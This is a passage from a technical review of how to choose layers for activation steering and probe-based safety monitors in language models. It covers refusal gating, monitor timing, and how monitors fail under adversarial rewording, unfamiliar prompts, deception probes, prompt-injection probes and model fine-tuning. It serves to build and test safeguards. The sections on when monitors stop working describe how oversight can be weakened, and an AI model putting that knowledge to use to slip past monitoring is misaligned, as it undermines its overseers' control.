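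It is easier for a developer to start by dividing the inputs into two or three groups that might need different treatment, such as questions that call for agreement and questions that call for disagreement, and running a layer sweep on each. If the best layers differ, a small classifier can choose between them. A learned selector is worth building only if it beats this arrangement on new inputs. Free writing usually has no single answer to predict, so either method's gains on yes-or-no questions may not carry over to it.

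No choice of layers will correct the model's answer on every input. The model strongly favoured the wrong answer on 206 test inputs, and none of the methods, including the exhaustive search, changed its answer on 155 of them.

### The same method on other models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier papers had tried these methods on only a few models each. Two of the methods, task vectors and function vectors, depend directly on the choice of layer. Both are meant to make a model do a simple task, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, without any examples in the prompt.

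To make a task vector, the researchers give the model a prompt with five examples and save its activation at one layer. When the model reads a new prompt, they replace the ordinary activation with the saved one. They make a function vector by summing the average outputs of selected attention heads, and they add it to the activation at one layer. They tried every layer and counted how often the best result came close to the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

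| Share of five-example accuracy reached | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after a search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With the default settings, function vectors reached 90% of five-example accuracy in only a fifth of the combinations of model and task, even at the best layer. Searching over the number of heads and the strength raised that share to 52%, but this is probably optimistic. In a 32-layer model, the search covers up to 2,048 settings (8 head counts × 8 strengths × 32 layers). Each setting's accuracy is measured on 50 word pairs, with a standard error of about 7 points when accuracy is near 50%, so picking the highest score introduces a large selection error.

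The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors worked across tasks in GPT-J, one of the models from the original research, but failed on many of the same tasks in Qwen2 7B. All seven models with at least 13 billion parameters responded reasonably well to task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' vocabulary size, number of layers and attention heads, and other design features, but found no pattern that explained the failures. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's specifications whether a published choice of layer will work.

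The third method, DoLa, compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen between the two. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of the first Llama 7B model from 26% to 32%. It made no difference in Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, and in Qwen 2 72B accuracy fell from 44% to 39%. DoLa relied on a pattern across layers that most of the models other than the first Llama didn't share. In many of the models, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so the earlier layers held little information about which was right.

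None of these methods uses a difference of means, and all the vector tasks have short, fixed answers, so the failure rates don't apply directly to steering refusal or sycophancy. But the study covers far more models than any sweep of difference-of-means vectors described so far, and it gives little reason to expect the best layer to be the same in another model.

### Mapping a layer by relative depth

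The usual way to carry a layer over to a model of different depth is to keep its relative depth the same:

new layer = old layer × (new number of layers / old number of layers)

Layer 20 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.625, which corresponds to layer 30 in a 48-layer model (20 × 48/32). If a paper numbers its layers from zero, its layer 20 is the 21st, and the equivalent position falls between the 31st and 32nd layers. Numbering slips are common; for example, Bigelow and colleagues give the number of a layer they steered as 9 in one place and 8 in another.

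The number of layers in a range also needs to scale with the model's depth. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) steers four consecutive layers in models with 28 and 36 layers, but eight in a model with 64, so that the range covers a similar share of each network.

The formula would be exact if each stage of processing took up the same fraction of the layers in a deeper network. This is somewhat plausible within a model family, because Liu and colleagues found that each middle layer does less in the deeper members of one family. In different families, the stages can begin and end at different points, as Busigin and Pinter found for the stage that joins word pieces into words.

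Predicting the best layer from its relative depth in another model can be far off. In Gadgil and colleagues' experiments, the best fixed layer for most behaviours was 11 or 13 of 32 in Llama, which corresponds to 14 or 16 in a 40-layer model. In their 40-layer Qwen model, the best layer was usually 21 or 31, at least five layers later than predicted.

Qwen models seem to need later layers than Llama models more generally. Raj found the same when steering newer versions of both. For reading, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 24 text-classification tasks in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. The probes worked best at a relative depth of about 0.7 in Qwen3 and 0.5 in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Since three studies using different tasks and model versions agree, a developer moving from Llama to Qwen should extend the search towards later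 layers instead of centring it on the mapped layer.

For the 48-layer model, a reasonable first test would cover every second layer from 24 to 36, centred on layer 30. This window spans about the same share of the network as Raj's nine-layer window. Adding layers 14 and 44 checks whether the whole window is in the wrong place. The test then takes nine runs at each strength, instead of 48 for the whole model. If layer 14 or 44 does as well as the best layer in the window, or if the best layer is at the window's edge, the developer should sweep the whole model. Whichever layer they choose, they have to derive the steering vector and its strength from the new model, because its activations have different directions and lengths.

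### Base models, mixtures of experts and recurrent models

Most steering research uses models tuned to follow instructions rather than base models, which have only learned to predict text. Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked better on average in tuned models, especially where the base version responded poorly. Task vectors mostly worked equally well or worse after tuning. These results don't show whether tuning changes which layer is best, so it would be unwise to choose a layer on a base model and use it on the tuned version without testing it again.

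In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) switched off experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to find which layers could spare them. The early and middle layers were fragile, but with half the experts removed from the last five of the 40 layers, 419 of 500 outputs were still good or similar to the original. This result is useful for making the model smaller, but it doesn't show that late layers are poor places to steer. Removing an expert takes away only one contribution to the residual stream, whereas a developer can make a steering vector as large as they like.

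Some of these models also mix kinds of layer. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, whose 40 layers repeat three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. A recurrent layer carries information from earlier tokens in a running summary, whereas an attention layer accesses each earlier token directly. Counting from one, the attention layers are 4, 8, 12 and so on. Layer 20 of an ordinary 32-layer model has the same relative depth as layer 25 here, which is recurrent, while layer 24 uses attention. A developer can add a vector after either kind, but testing every fourth layer would cover only one of them. Testing every third or fifth layer avoids this.

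State-space models such as Mamba use recurrent layers throughout. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) predicted that they might be easier to steer than transformers, because a change to the activations also enters the model's running summary of earlier tokens. Steering worked in Mamba 2.8B, but for many behaviours the effect was somewhat smaller than in a transformer of similar size. The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), one kind of steering at layer 20 of Mamba left accuracy on an instruction-following test unchanged, while the same steering at other layers reduced it noticeably.

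A tool for choosing layers, like the choice of layer itself, may not carry over to another kind of model. *Is One Layer Enough?* reports that early layers in all six of the tabular-data transformers it tested supported good predictions, but only with a separate decoder trained for each layer. The models' own decoders did not work on those layers. A logit lens applies the model's own decoder to intermediate layers, so a developer relying on one would have located the answer in much too late a layer.

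### Vision models and unfamiliar data

The clearest evidence that the best layer to read from depends on the data comes from vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026, *Layer by layer, module by module*) trained linear probes on every layer of a model with 86 million parameters. After they fine-tuned the model on a dataset, the last layers were best for classifying that dataset's images. Without fine-tuning, the last layers did worse the more the images seemed to differ from the model's original training data, and intermediate layers held up better, probably because the late layers had specialised in the categories the model learned first.

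They also probed different points inside each layer. A layer's MLP expands the vector to four times its length, applies a simple non-linear function, and compresses it back. The table compares probes on the layer's final output, which is the usual reading point, with probes on the expanded vector after the non-linear function. Each figure is the accuracy at the best layer.

| Images | Layer output | Expanded vector inside the MLP |
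|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of objects) | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered contrast | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 59.8% | 63.4% |

The expanded vector was better than the layer output on distorted images but worse on familiar ones. This advantage came from intermediate layers, and in the last layers the expanded vector's accuracy on distorted images fell sharply. So a developer has to choose the layer and the point inside it together. When a developer can't tell how unfamiliar the data will be, the paper recommends the rescaled vector that enters the MLP as a safer point.

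This first study used one small model. It ranked how unfamiliar each dataset was by how well the fine-tuned model did on it, so some datasets ranked as unfamiliar may only have been harder. The follow-up by Odonnat and colleagues is more convincing. It covers 15 vision models with up to 7 billion parameters and includes a controlled test of probes trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. As the test images became more distorted, the best reading point moved earlier.

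In the follow-up's nine language models, choosing both the layer and the point inside it gained more than choosing either alone. Reading the vector that enters the MLP at a relative depth of 0.6 improved accuracy over the final layer's output by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which was 86% of the gain from the best possible combination of layer and reading point. Choosing the best layer output for each model achieved only 39% of that gain, and choosing the best point inside the last layer did no better in eight of the nine models. Part of the benefit may come from rescaling the vector, which stops a few tokens with very long activations from dominating the average. A developer could check this with little extra computation by rescaling each layer output before training the probe.

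The language evidence doesn't support a general rule that a monitor for unfamiliar attacks should read an earlier layer. Al Zami and colleagues' later probe worked on an unfamiliar kind of lie, but their earlier one failed. Distorted photographs lose fine detail, whereas an unfamiliar lie may differ in its subject or in how the model tells it, and there is no reason for the same depth to suit both changes. A monitor's developer has to compare layers on data that differ from the training set in the way the real inputs are likely to.

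## Connecting a monitor to an intervention

Once a developer has chosen a reading layer and an intervention layer, the software can add the steering vector only when the monitor's score crosses a threshold. This avoids the side effects of steering on harmless inputs. However, a monitor that reads a late layer can trigger steering only after the earlier layers have processed that token, which is a problem if the intervention layer is one of them.

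### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, gave the model two vectors for each rule. The condition vector c recognises a kind of prompt, such as a harmful request, and the behaviour vector v makes the model refuse. Their method, known as CAST, changes an activation h to

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

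Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is the cosine between the two. The function f is 1 when the cosine is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The formula uses one h for both steps, but in practice the check and the addition happen at different layers.

The score is the cosine between an activation and its projection onto c, so it can't be negative. If c = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6, although they point in opposite directions along c. Harmful prompts can therefore score lower than harmless ones, and the intervention sometimes has to switch on when the score is below the threshold rather than above it. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model based on Llama 3 8B, the refusal vector switches on when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048.

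An automated search chose the combination of condition layer, threshold and comparison direction with the highest F1 on training prompts. Lee and colleagues chose the behaviour layers and steering strength by hand. The table shows four of their seven models. The three figures in each group are the refusal rates without steering, with constant steering and with conditional steering, in that order.

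| Model | Condition layer | Behaviour layers | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 7 of 32 | 15, 17–24 | 19 / 98 / 83 | 1 / 92 / 2 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 8 of 24 | 10–20 | 46 / 100 / 91 | 0 / 96 / 2 |
| Zephyr Beta | 2 of 32 | 10–28, every second | 36 / 99 / 88 | 0 / 95 / 7 |
| Danube 3 | 15 of 24 | 17–22 | 46 / 77 / 70 | 1 / 46 / 2 |

In these cases, the condition layer comes before all the behaviour layers, so steering can start in the same forward pass. This order is partly by design, since Lee and colleagues report searching only the first half of each network. Danube's layer 15 is outside that half, so they must have searched further in that model than they describe.

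The refusal rates also show roughly how well the condition works as a monitor. If Hermes refuses at its ordinary rate when the check misses a prompt, the check caught about 81% of harmful prompts and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless ones. Both figures probably make the check look better than it is, because the harmful training prompts were variations on prompts from the collection used for testing, and the harmless ones were everyday instructions that seldom touch on anything dangerous. The count of refusals also included any answer containing a word such as "harmful" or "illegal", so an answer that warned the user and then complied would have counted as a refusal.

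### Gates that check every token

CAST checks the prompt once and, if the condition holds, steers the whole answer. Several later methods repeat the check at every token. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) write such methods in *GAPS* as h + α·g(h)·v, where h is the activation, α is the steering strength, g is a gate between 0 and 1, and v is the steering vector. In DSAS (Ferrando and colleagues, 2025), g is the output of a probe, so weak signs of the behaviour lead to weak steering. GAPS adds a gate for each number in the activation and changes that number only if its current value is more typical of the unwanted behaviour.

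Steering Gemma 3 4B at layer 15 reduced toxic continuations from 6.5% to 3.7% with CAST, 3.5% with DSAS, and 0.5% with DSAS and GAPS combined. These gates read the same layer that they change, so the monitor's result is always available in time for the intervention.

A gate of this kind needs a probe that works on individual tokens of an unfinished answer. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe trained on last-token activations put the chance of a correct answer below 50% at 93% of tokens, so the gate steered almost constantly. Constant steering lowered accuracy by 8 points on 300 medical questions. The best gates reduced this loss to about zero, but none reliably improved on the unsteered model. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) also found no benefit from steering along the direction of a hallucination probe, which corrected no errors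 in seven models at six strengths.

Comparing a gate with one that opens equally often but at random tests whether the monitor's timing helps. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models away from redundant self-doubt, and one version uses a probe to withhold steering where a useful check may be starting. Accuracy was 86.75% with the probe and 87.75% with steering skipped at random, so the probe's timing gave no measurable benefit.

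A layer that predicts failure well over a whole run may be a poor choice for deciding when to intervene. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) studied AI agents that receive a corrective message partway through a task. The best detectors of failing runs were not the best at finding the step at which to intervene. Intervening at a random step also lowered the average score of runs that would have succeeded.

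### A reading that writes the vector

A monitor can also decide which vector to add. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, worked with LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. To make it safer, they took the activation of the last prompt token at layer 30, passed it through a small network g, and added the result at layer 15 to every token of the answer:

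h_15(answer token) ← h_15(answer token) + α · g(h_30(last prompt token))

Layer 30 is called the context layer. Two continuations were appended to each training prompt, one with the desired behaviour and one without, and g was trained to predict the difference between their activations at layer 15.

They chose the steering layer and the context layer separately. To choose the steering layer, they tried every third layer on 200 training prompts and counted the answers containing words such as "dangerous". Layer 15 did best on this measure. To choose the context layer, they compared how accurately g predicted the vectors from each of seven layers. All but the very early layers worked well, and deeper ones did slightly better. For reducing hallucinations, they used layer 14 as both the steering layer and the context layer.

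The method lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 0.276 to 0.082. A fixed vector built only from warnings about harm lowered it to 0.089, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The predicted vector had a clearer advantage on legal, financial and health questions, where the model should recommend an expert. The model did so in 39.5% of answers with the predicted vector, compared with 27.6% with the fixed vector and 25% without steering. Gadgil and colleagues point out that CAST is a special case of this method in which the network can output only v or zero.

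A monitor can read layer 30 during the prompt and use the result to steer layer 15 during the answer, even though layer 15 comes earlier in the network, because the model finishes the whole prompt before it processes the first token of the answer.

### When the alarm comes too late

The difficulty is greater when the danger appears while the model is answering. For example, Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probe for Llama 3.1 8B reads layer 20, but steering should be applied at layers 6 to 10.

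The model's stored keys and values determine what an intervention can still change. At every layer, attention stores a key vector and a value vector for each token. The key determines how much later tokens attend to this one, and the value carries the information they receive from it. Layer 7 computes its key and value from the activation after layer 6. Steering from layer 6 therefore changes a token's keys and values from layer 7 upwards, but not those in lower layers.

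The table compares five ways to connect the two layers. Its statements about stored entries are deductions from the architecture, not experimental results.

| Option | Where steering starts | Stored keys and values | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act from the next token | The token after the alarm | All earlier entries stay unsteered | At least one word escapes |
| Run the token again | The token that raised the alarm | The rerun replaces that token's entries from layer 7 up | Extra computation and delay |
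| Decide from the prompt | The start of the answer | The prompt's entries stay unsteered unless the model reads it again | Misses danger that appears later |
| Read at layer 6 or earlier | The token that raised the alarm | New entries from layer 7 up carry the change | Weaker probe |
| Steer at layer 20 or later | The token that raised the alarm | Only new entries from layer 21 up carry the change | Weaker effect |

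The simplest option is to start steering on the forward pass after the one that triggers the monitor. The triggering pass also picks the next word, so that word is not steered. This matters most at the start of a response, where "Sure" and "Sorry" lead to different answers. The formula of Parekh and colleagues, as written, has this gap because the model picks its first word at the last prompt token, which they do not steer.

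The steered tokens also keep attending to unsteered cache entries, which can number in the thousands after a long prompt. Switching steering off doesn't fully remove its effect, because the entries stored while it was on continue to influence later tokens. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, warn that the effects of steering at every step can build up through these stored entries until they harm the text.

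Running the token again adds little computation when alarms are rare. In a 32-layer model, the software can save the activation after layer 6, stop at the alarm after layer 20, and run layers 7 to 32 with steering on. That makes 20 + 26 = 46 layers instead of 32, or 44% more for that token. If one token in a hundred raises an alarm, the total rises by 0.44%. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) discards the last few tokens when a classifier's score passes a threshold, then generates them again with steering. With this method, a service that shows users each word immediately would have to hold some text back, and it would need a limit on retries in case the new text raises another alarm.

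A monitor that decides from the prompt can use any layer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) computes its gate at the last prompt token and reuses it for the whole answer. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes averaging activations over the first eight tokens of the prompt. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a gate based on this average could not detect a harmful request at the end of a long message. An agent also receives web pages and tool results after the prompt, and the monitor should check each of these before the agent continues.

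If a monitor flags the prompt, the developer can edit the stored keys and values instead of steering every token. To encourage step-by-step reasoning, Belitsky and colleagues add vectors to the keys and values of the last prompt token at every layer, once, before the answer starts. They then append a neutral token, such as a line break, so that the model uses the edited entries when it picks its first word. Accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions rose by 0.9 to 5 points in all six models, but results on school maths problems were mixed. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) changes only the values, and in Qwen3-8B the middle third of the layers accounted for the full effect. Both studies made the edit without waiting for an alarm, so its use in response to one remains untested.

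The last two options avoid the delay by moving one of the layers. Moving the high-stakes probe from layer 20 to layer 8 would cut its recall from 49% to 36% at a 1% false-alarm rate, by the earlier rough estimate, and layer 8 would still be too late to steer layers 6 and 7. Steering later can hurt performance much more, as Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness in the same model showed. Larger models may leave more layers for steering after the probe becomes accurate. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40, in the middle of the plateau where its probe is accurate, so that the change can still affect half the network.

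The easiest way to compare the options is to multiply the share of cases the monitor catches by the share of caught cases that steering fixes. Suppose, with invented success rates, that there are 1,000 high-stakes requests and steering fixes 60% of caught cases when it starts one token late, 70% when it starts on time, and 20% when it acts at layer 20. Steering from the next token would then fix 1,000 × 0.49 × 0.6 = 294 cases. Reading early would fix 1,000 × 0.36 × 0.7 = 252, and steering at layer 20 would fix 1,000 × 0.49 × 0.2 = 98.

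When the danger is visible in the prompt, it is probably best to monitor the prompt at layer 20 and, if the monitor raises an alarm, process the prompt again with steering on. Monitoring and steering can then each be done at the layer that suits them best, and only prompts that raise an alarm are processed twice. This recommendation is based on the architecture, and a developer should test it against steering from the next token onward.

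### Why a falling score need not mean falling risk

Steering at layers 6 to 10 also shifts the score of a probe at layer 20. If the probe's weights are w and the steering vector αv reaches layer 20 unchanged, the score shifts by α·(w·v), regardless of what the model writes. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0, a dangerous request scores 3 without steering, and α·(w·v) is −5. Steering lowers the score to −2, so the alarm doesn't go off, even if the answer is as harmful as before.

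*ContextEcho* (2026) reports a case in which steering moved an internal reading back towards normal but did not restore the behaviour. The paper examines how models drift from their usual assistant style during long coding sessions. The experiment steered Qwen3-32B at layer 32 along a direction associated with that style, at three strengths. The internal reading was bound to move because the added vector lay along the direction being measured. However, another model's rating of the answers did not recover, and its correlation with the internal reading was −0.80 across the four conditions, including no steering. Four points are very few, and the experiment did not check fluency, so damaged text may explain part of the result. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) treats rising probe scores at the steered layer as a sign that steering works. The *ContextEcho*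 result is a reason to give more weight to the agents' actual choices.

A gate that responds to its own effects can also become unstable. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, analyse this with a simple model in which s_t is how closely token t matches the desired behaviour:

s_(t+1) = φ·s_t + (1 − φ)·s_0 + g·m_t + noise

Here φ is how much of the score carries over to the next token, s_0 is the score's level without steering, and g is the effect of steering a token on the score. The gate m_t is 1 if the software steers token t and 0 if not. Suppose the probability of steering rises by κ for each unit that the score falls short of a target. The score's expected distance from its resting point is then multiplied by φ − gκ at every token.

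With φ = 0.6 and g = 0.5, a gate with κ = 1 multiplies the distance by 0.1 at each step. With κ = 2 the factor is −0.4, so the score overshoots each time but still settles. With κ = 4 it is −1.4, and the swings grow until the gate alternates between always steering and never steering. Eshraghi and colleagues add a second term that responds to recent tokens as well as the current one, and derive limits on both terms that guarantee stability in this simplified model only. Even a stable gate controls only the score, so they measured the behaviour separately.

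### Getting a reading that steering has not changed

The simplest remedy is to read the activations just before the first steering vector is added. Steering does not directly affect that reading, because the layers up to that point use keys and values computed before the steering point, for earlier tokens as well as the current one. Earlier steering can still influence the reading through the words the model has written, but that influence is legitimate because those words are part of the conversation. With steering at layers 6 to 10, the reading has to come from layer 6 or earlier. This too is a deduction from the architecture.

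A developer who needs the probe at layer 20 can let it switch steering on but never off. A false alarm then keeps steering on for the rest of the answer, but steering cannot turn itself off by lowering the probe's score. Adding the known shift α·(w·v) back to the score is less reliable, because it leaves out the vector's effect on the layers in between.

Another remedy is to run an unsteered copy of the model on the same text. The two copies share everything up to layer 6, so a monitor at layer 20 needs only layers 7 to 20 of the second copy. That adds 14 layers per token, or 44% in a 32-layer model, plus memory for a second set of keys and values. The unsteered copy shows whether the conversation would still raise an alarm without steering, which helps in deciding when to stop steering. It can't show whether the steered answer is safe. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses an unsteered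 comparison to choose the steering strength. It picks the largest strength that keeps the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities below a limit, which restrains side effects but doesn't check that the behaviour improved.

Judging whether steering worked requires checking what the model does. For a robot, this check can be a physical measurement. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the steering strength depends on the gap between the target and current values of a quantity such as height. For text, a separate classifier can check the answer, as the second stage of a monitoring cascade already does, but it should read the whole answer. In one failure that Parekh and colleagues report, the steered model discussed how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, then ended by advising against it.

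## Guarding against layer choices that stop holding

A safeguard that both monitors and steers a model depends on two depths. It must monitor at a layer where the property is already readable, and steer while later layers still have to use the information being changed. Both depths vary with the task and the model. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the direction for a persona changed sharply at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and at layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32, then stayed stable through the remaining layers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that models recognise a request they should refuse and carry out the refusal in different layers, so an update could change one depth and not the other.

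Ordinary training doesn't keep these boundaries in place, because it rewards the right output, which many internal arrangements can produce. For example, training could apply a rotation Q to every vector in the residual stream and change the weights that read and write the stream to match. The model's answers would stay the same, but an existing probe's score for an activation h would change from w·h + b to w·Qh + b. A probe with w = (3, 1) and b = −9 scores the activation (5, 2) at 8. After a 90-degree rotation, the activation is (−2, 5) and scores −10, so the probe misses it. Real updates start from the existing weights and usually move activations much less than this, so only measurements can show how often a choice of layer fails.

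### Rewording the inputs

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested whether steering still works after small changes in wording. They steered five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about six personas. They computed the steering vectors in four ways: as a difference of means, as the direction in which activations vary most, as the weights of a probe, and with a method that adapts the change to each input. An automated search then found small edits to each question that were meant to preserve its meaning but lowered the steered model's probability of giving the answer that matched the persona. The results therefore show how steering performs against wording chosen to defeat it, which is a much harsher test than ordinary typing errors.

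The main measure, directional robustness, is the share of questions on which steering moves the answer in the intended direction. The largest fall after the rewording was 64 percentage points, from 74% to 10%, when Qwen3 14B was steered towards self-improvement. In many other cases the measure was close to 50% both before and after the rewording, as it would be for a vector that always favours "Yes", so steering probably never worked in those cases.

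The fall in the probability of the matching answer is weaker evidence. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average probability of the conscientious answer was 94% both without steering and with one kind of steering, and rewording cut it to 14%. Because steering had not changed the average, the fall mainly shows that rewording changed the answer the model gives without steering. Le and Le also conclude that rewording weakens steering on nearly every question, but their full results differ by model. On average, rewording weakened the effect on 85% of questions in Llama 3.2 3B, 80% in Qwen3 14B and 47% in Qwen3 4B. If rewording had no systematic effect, it would weaken steering on about half of the questions.

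In a separate experiment, they reworded the 800 training questions for each persona, recomputed the vectors and ran LayerNavigator again. They report in their summary that the chosen layer moved by up to 17 positions, but their full results include average moves of 20 and 21. Most moves were smaller, with a median of about 4 layers across the 120 combinations of model, persona and type of vector. Of the 27 combinations with a move of at least 10 layers, 16 used the direction of greatest variation. The largest average move with difference-of-means vectors was 11 layers.

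A moved peak means that the score is now highest at a different layer, but it doesn't show how much of the steering effect a developer would lose by switching to that layer. The loss depends on how steep the steering curve is between the two layers. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep of Llama 3.1 8B, steering sentiment at layer 16 instead of layer 28 would reduce the effect by 2%. Steering truthfulness at layer 18 instead of layer 10 would reduce it by 74%, although those two layers are closer together.

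Le and Le also steered at every layer to find the one that worked best. For difference-of-means vectors, the median distance between that layer and LayerNavigator's choice grew from 1 layer with the original questions to about 5 with the reworded ones. LayerNavigator's choices therefore got worse, though the distance alone doesn't show how much steering effectiveness was lost. This experiment also reworded the developer's own examples. A user who rewords a question can weaken steering at a fixed layer but can't change which layer is steered.

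A steering vector can change without losing its effect. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. They pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well.

When computed from reworded examples, difference-of-means vectors and directions of greatest variation recovered some of their effect on reworded questions, mostly in the larger models, and usually worked as well as before on the original questions. Probe weights improved less, and the adaptive method hardly improved at all. LayerNavigator often failed to find the layer where the new vectors worked best, so a developer who uses reworded examples should choose the layer with a steering sweep that includes reworded questions.

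### A layer chosen on one kind of prompt

A layer that works well for a monitor on some prompts can fail on others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in Llama 3.1 8B. On sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 at layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked almost every true statement below the false ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

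One explanation is that the early layers encode whether the city and the country belong together but don't yet combine this with the word "not". This fits the measurements at layer 7, where a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that stays the same under negation explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the direction that stays the same dominated. A developer who tested only affirmative sentences would have had no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 6.

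The layer at which a probe can read truth also depends on the task. It was much deeper for arithmetic, and for counting how many of five cities are in a given country, than for single facts. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting the statement, changed the probe's direction. For simple facts the two directions were almost at right angles, so a monitor built on bare statements may fail when users ask questions about them.

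Such failures show up when the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The median AUROC across six models was 0.99 in the standard test but fell to 0.87 when the harmless examples were the same conversations without the attack. Probes whose training data included such matched conversations reached 0.98 in both tests, at least in applications that were also in the training data.

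Better training data fixed the problem in that case, but changing the layer often doesn't. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests in Gemma 3 4B scored 99.7 on familiar data and 38.4 on new data at a middle layer. Scores fell from 94.2 to 24.0 at the first layer and from 99.6 to 34.2 at the last. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples explained about 71% of the variation in deception probes' performance, while the layer explained 3% to 6%. The layer's share depends on which layers were compared, and the negated sentences show that the choice of layer can still determine whether a probe works or gets its answers completely reversed. Even so, a developer whose monitor fails on new prompts should look at the training data before changing the layer.

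### Interventions that reverse

A positive average effect can hide inputs on which steering backfires, unless the developer counts those inputs separately. If steering raises the probability of refusal by 0.20 on three-quarters of harmful prompts and lowers it by 0.20 on the rest, the average change is still +0.10. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) cites earlier work in which steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 3% to 50% of examples in some combinations of model, dataset and layer.

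Torop and colleagues also found vectors that reverse on average. They steered the outputs of single attention heads in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some vectors separated examples with and without a concept very well, yet adding them made the model express the concept less. To detect this without generating text, the researchers measured how steering one head changes the scores of later heads that also detect the concept:

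κ = (average change in the later head's score) / (standard deviation of that score)

If adding the vector gives mostly negative values of κ, the later heads respond as if the concept were absent, and the developer should try the opposite sign. Choosing signs this way improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The researchers treat κ as a correlate of the reversal rather than its cause, so the developer still needs to test the final behaviour. The evidence comes from single heads, and vectors added to the whole residual stream may reverse less often.

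Changing a steering vector's sign fixes it if it has the opposite of the intended effect on most inputs. If the effect is reversed on only a quarter of inputs, changing the sign would help that quarter and harm the rest. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the contrastive pairs' differences in activation agreed in direction, so low agreement is an early sign that steering may be unreliable.

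Some reported reversals may just be weak effects. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* reports that difference-of-means vectors are inverted on three of its four tasks, even at the best layer. Its examples have average effects of −0.028, −0.010 and −0.006, which could easily be noise around zero. The developer needs a confidence interval for the average effect before deciding whether to flip the vector's sign or abandon it.

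### When the model changes

Developers often update a model without rebuilding its monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes trained on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested them after twelve kinds of update. These included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits; LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights; and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The tests covered six layers, from 4 to 24.

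Quantization did little harm to the probes. Their AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases and never dropped below 0.70. After fine-tuning with LoRA, it fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and after QLoRA in 54%. With each method, it ended below 0.70 in about 14% of cases. LoRA damaged probes at most depths. QLoRA did the most damage around the middle layers, which many monitors use.

The damage also depended on what the probe detects. The table gives the results over all the updates, including quantization.

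| Monitor | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-alarm rate | Cases where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Unsafe requests against safe lookalikes | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

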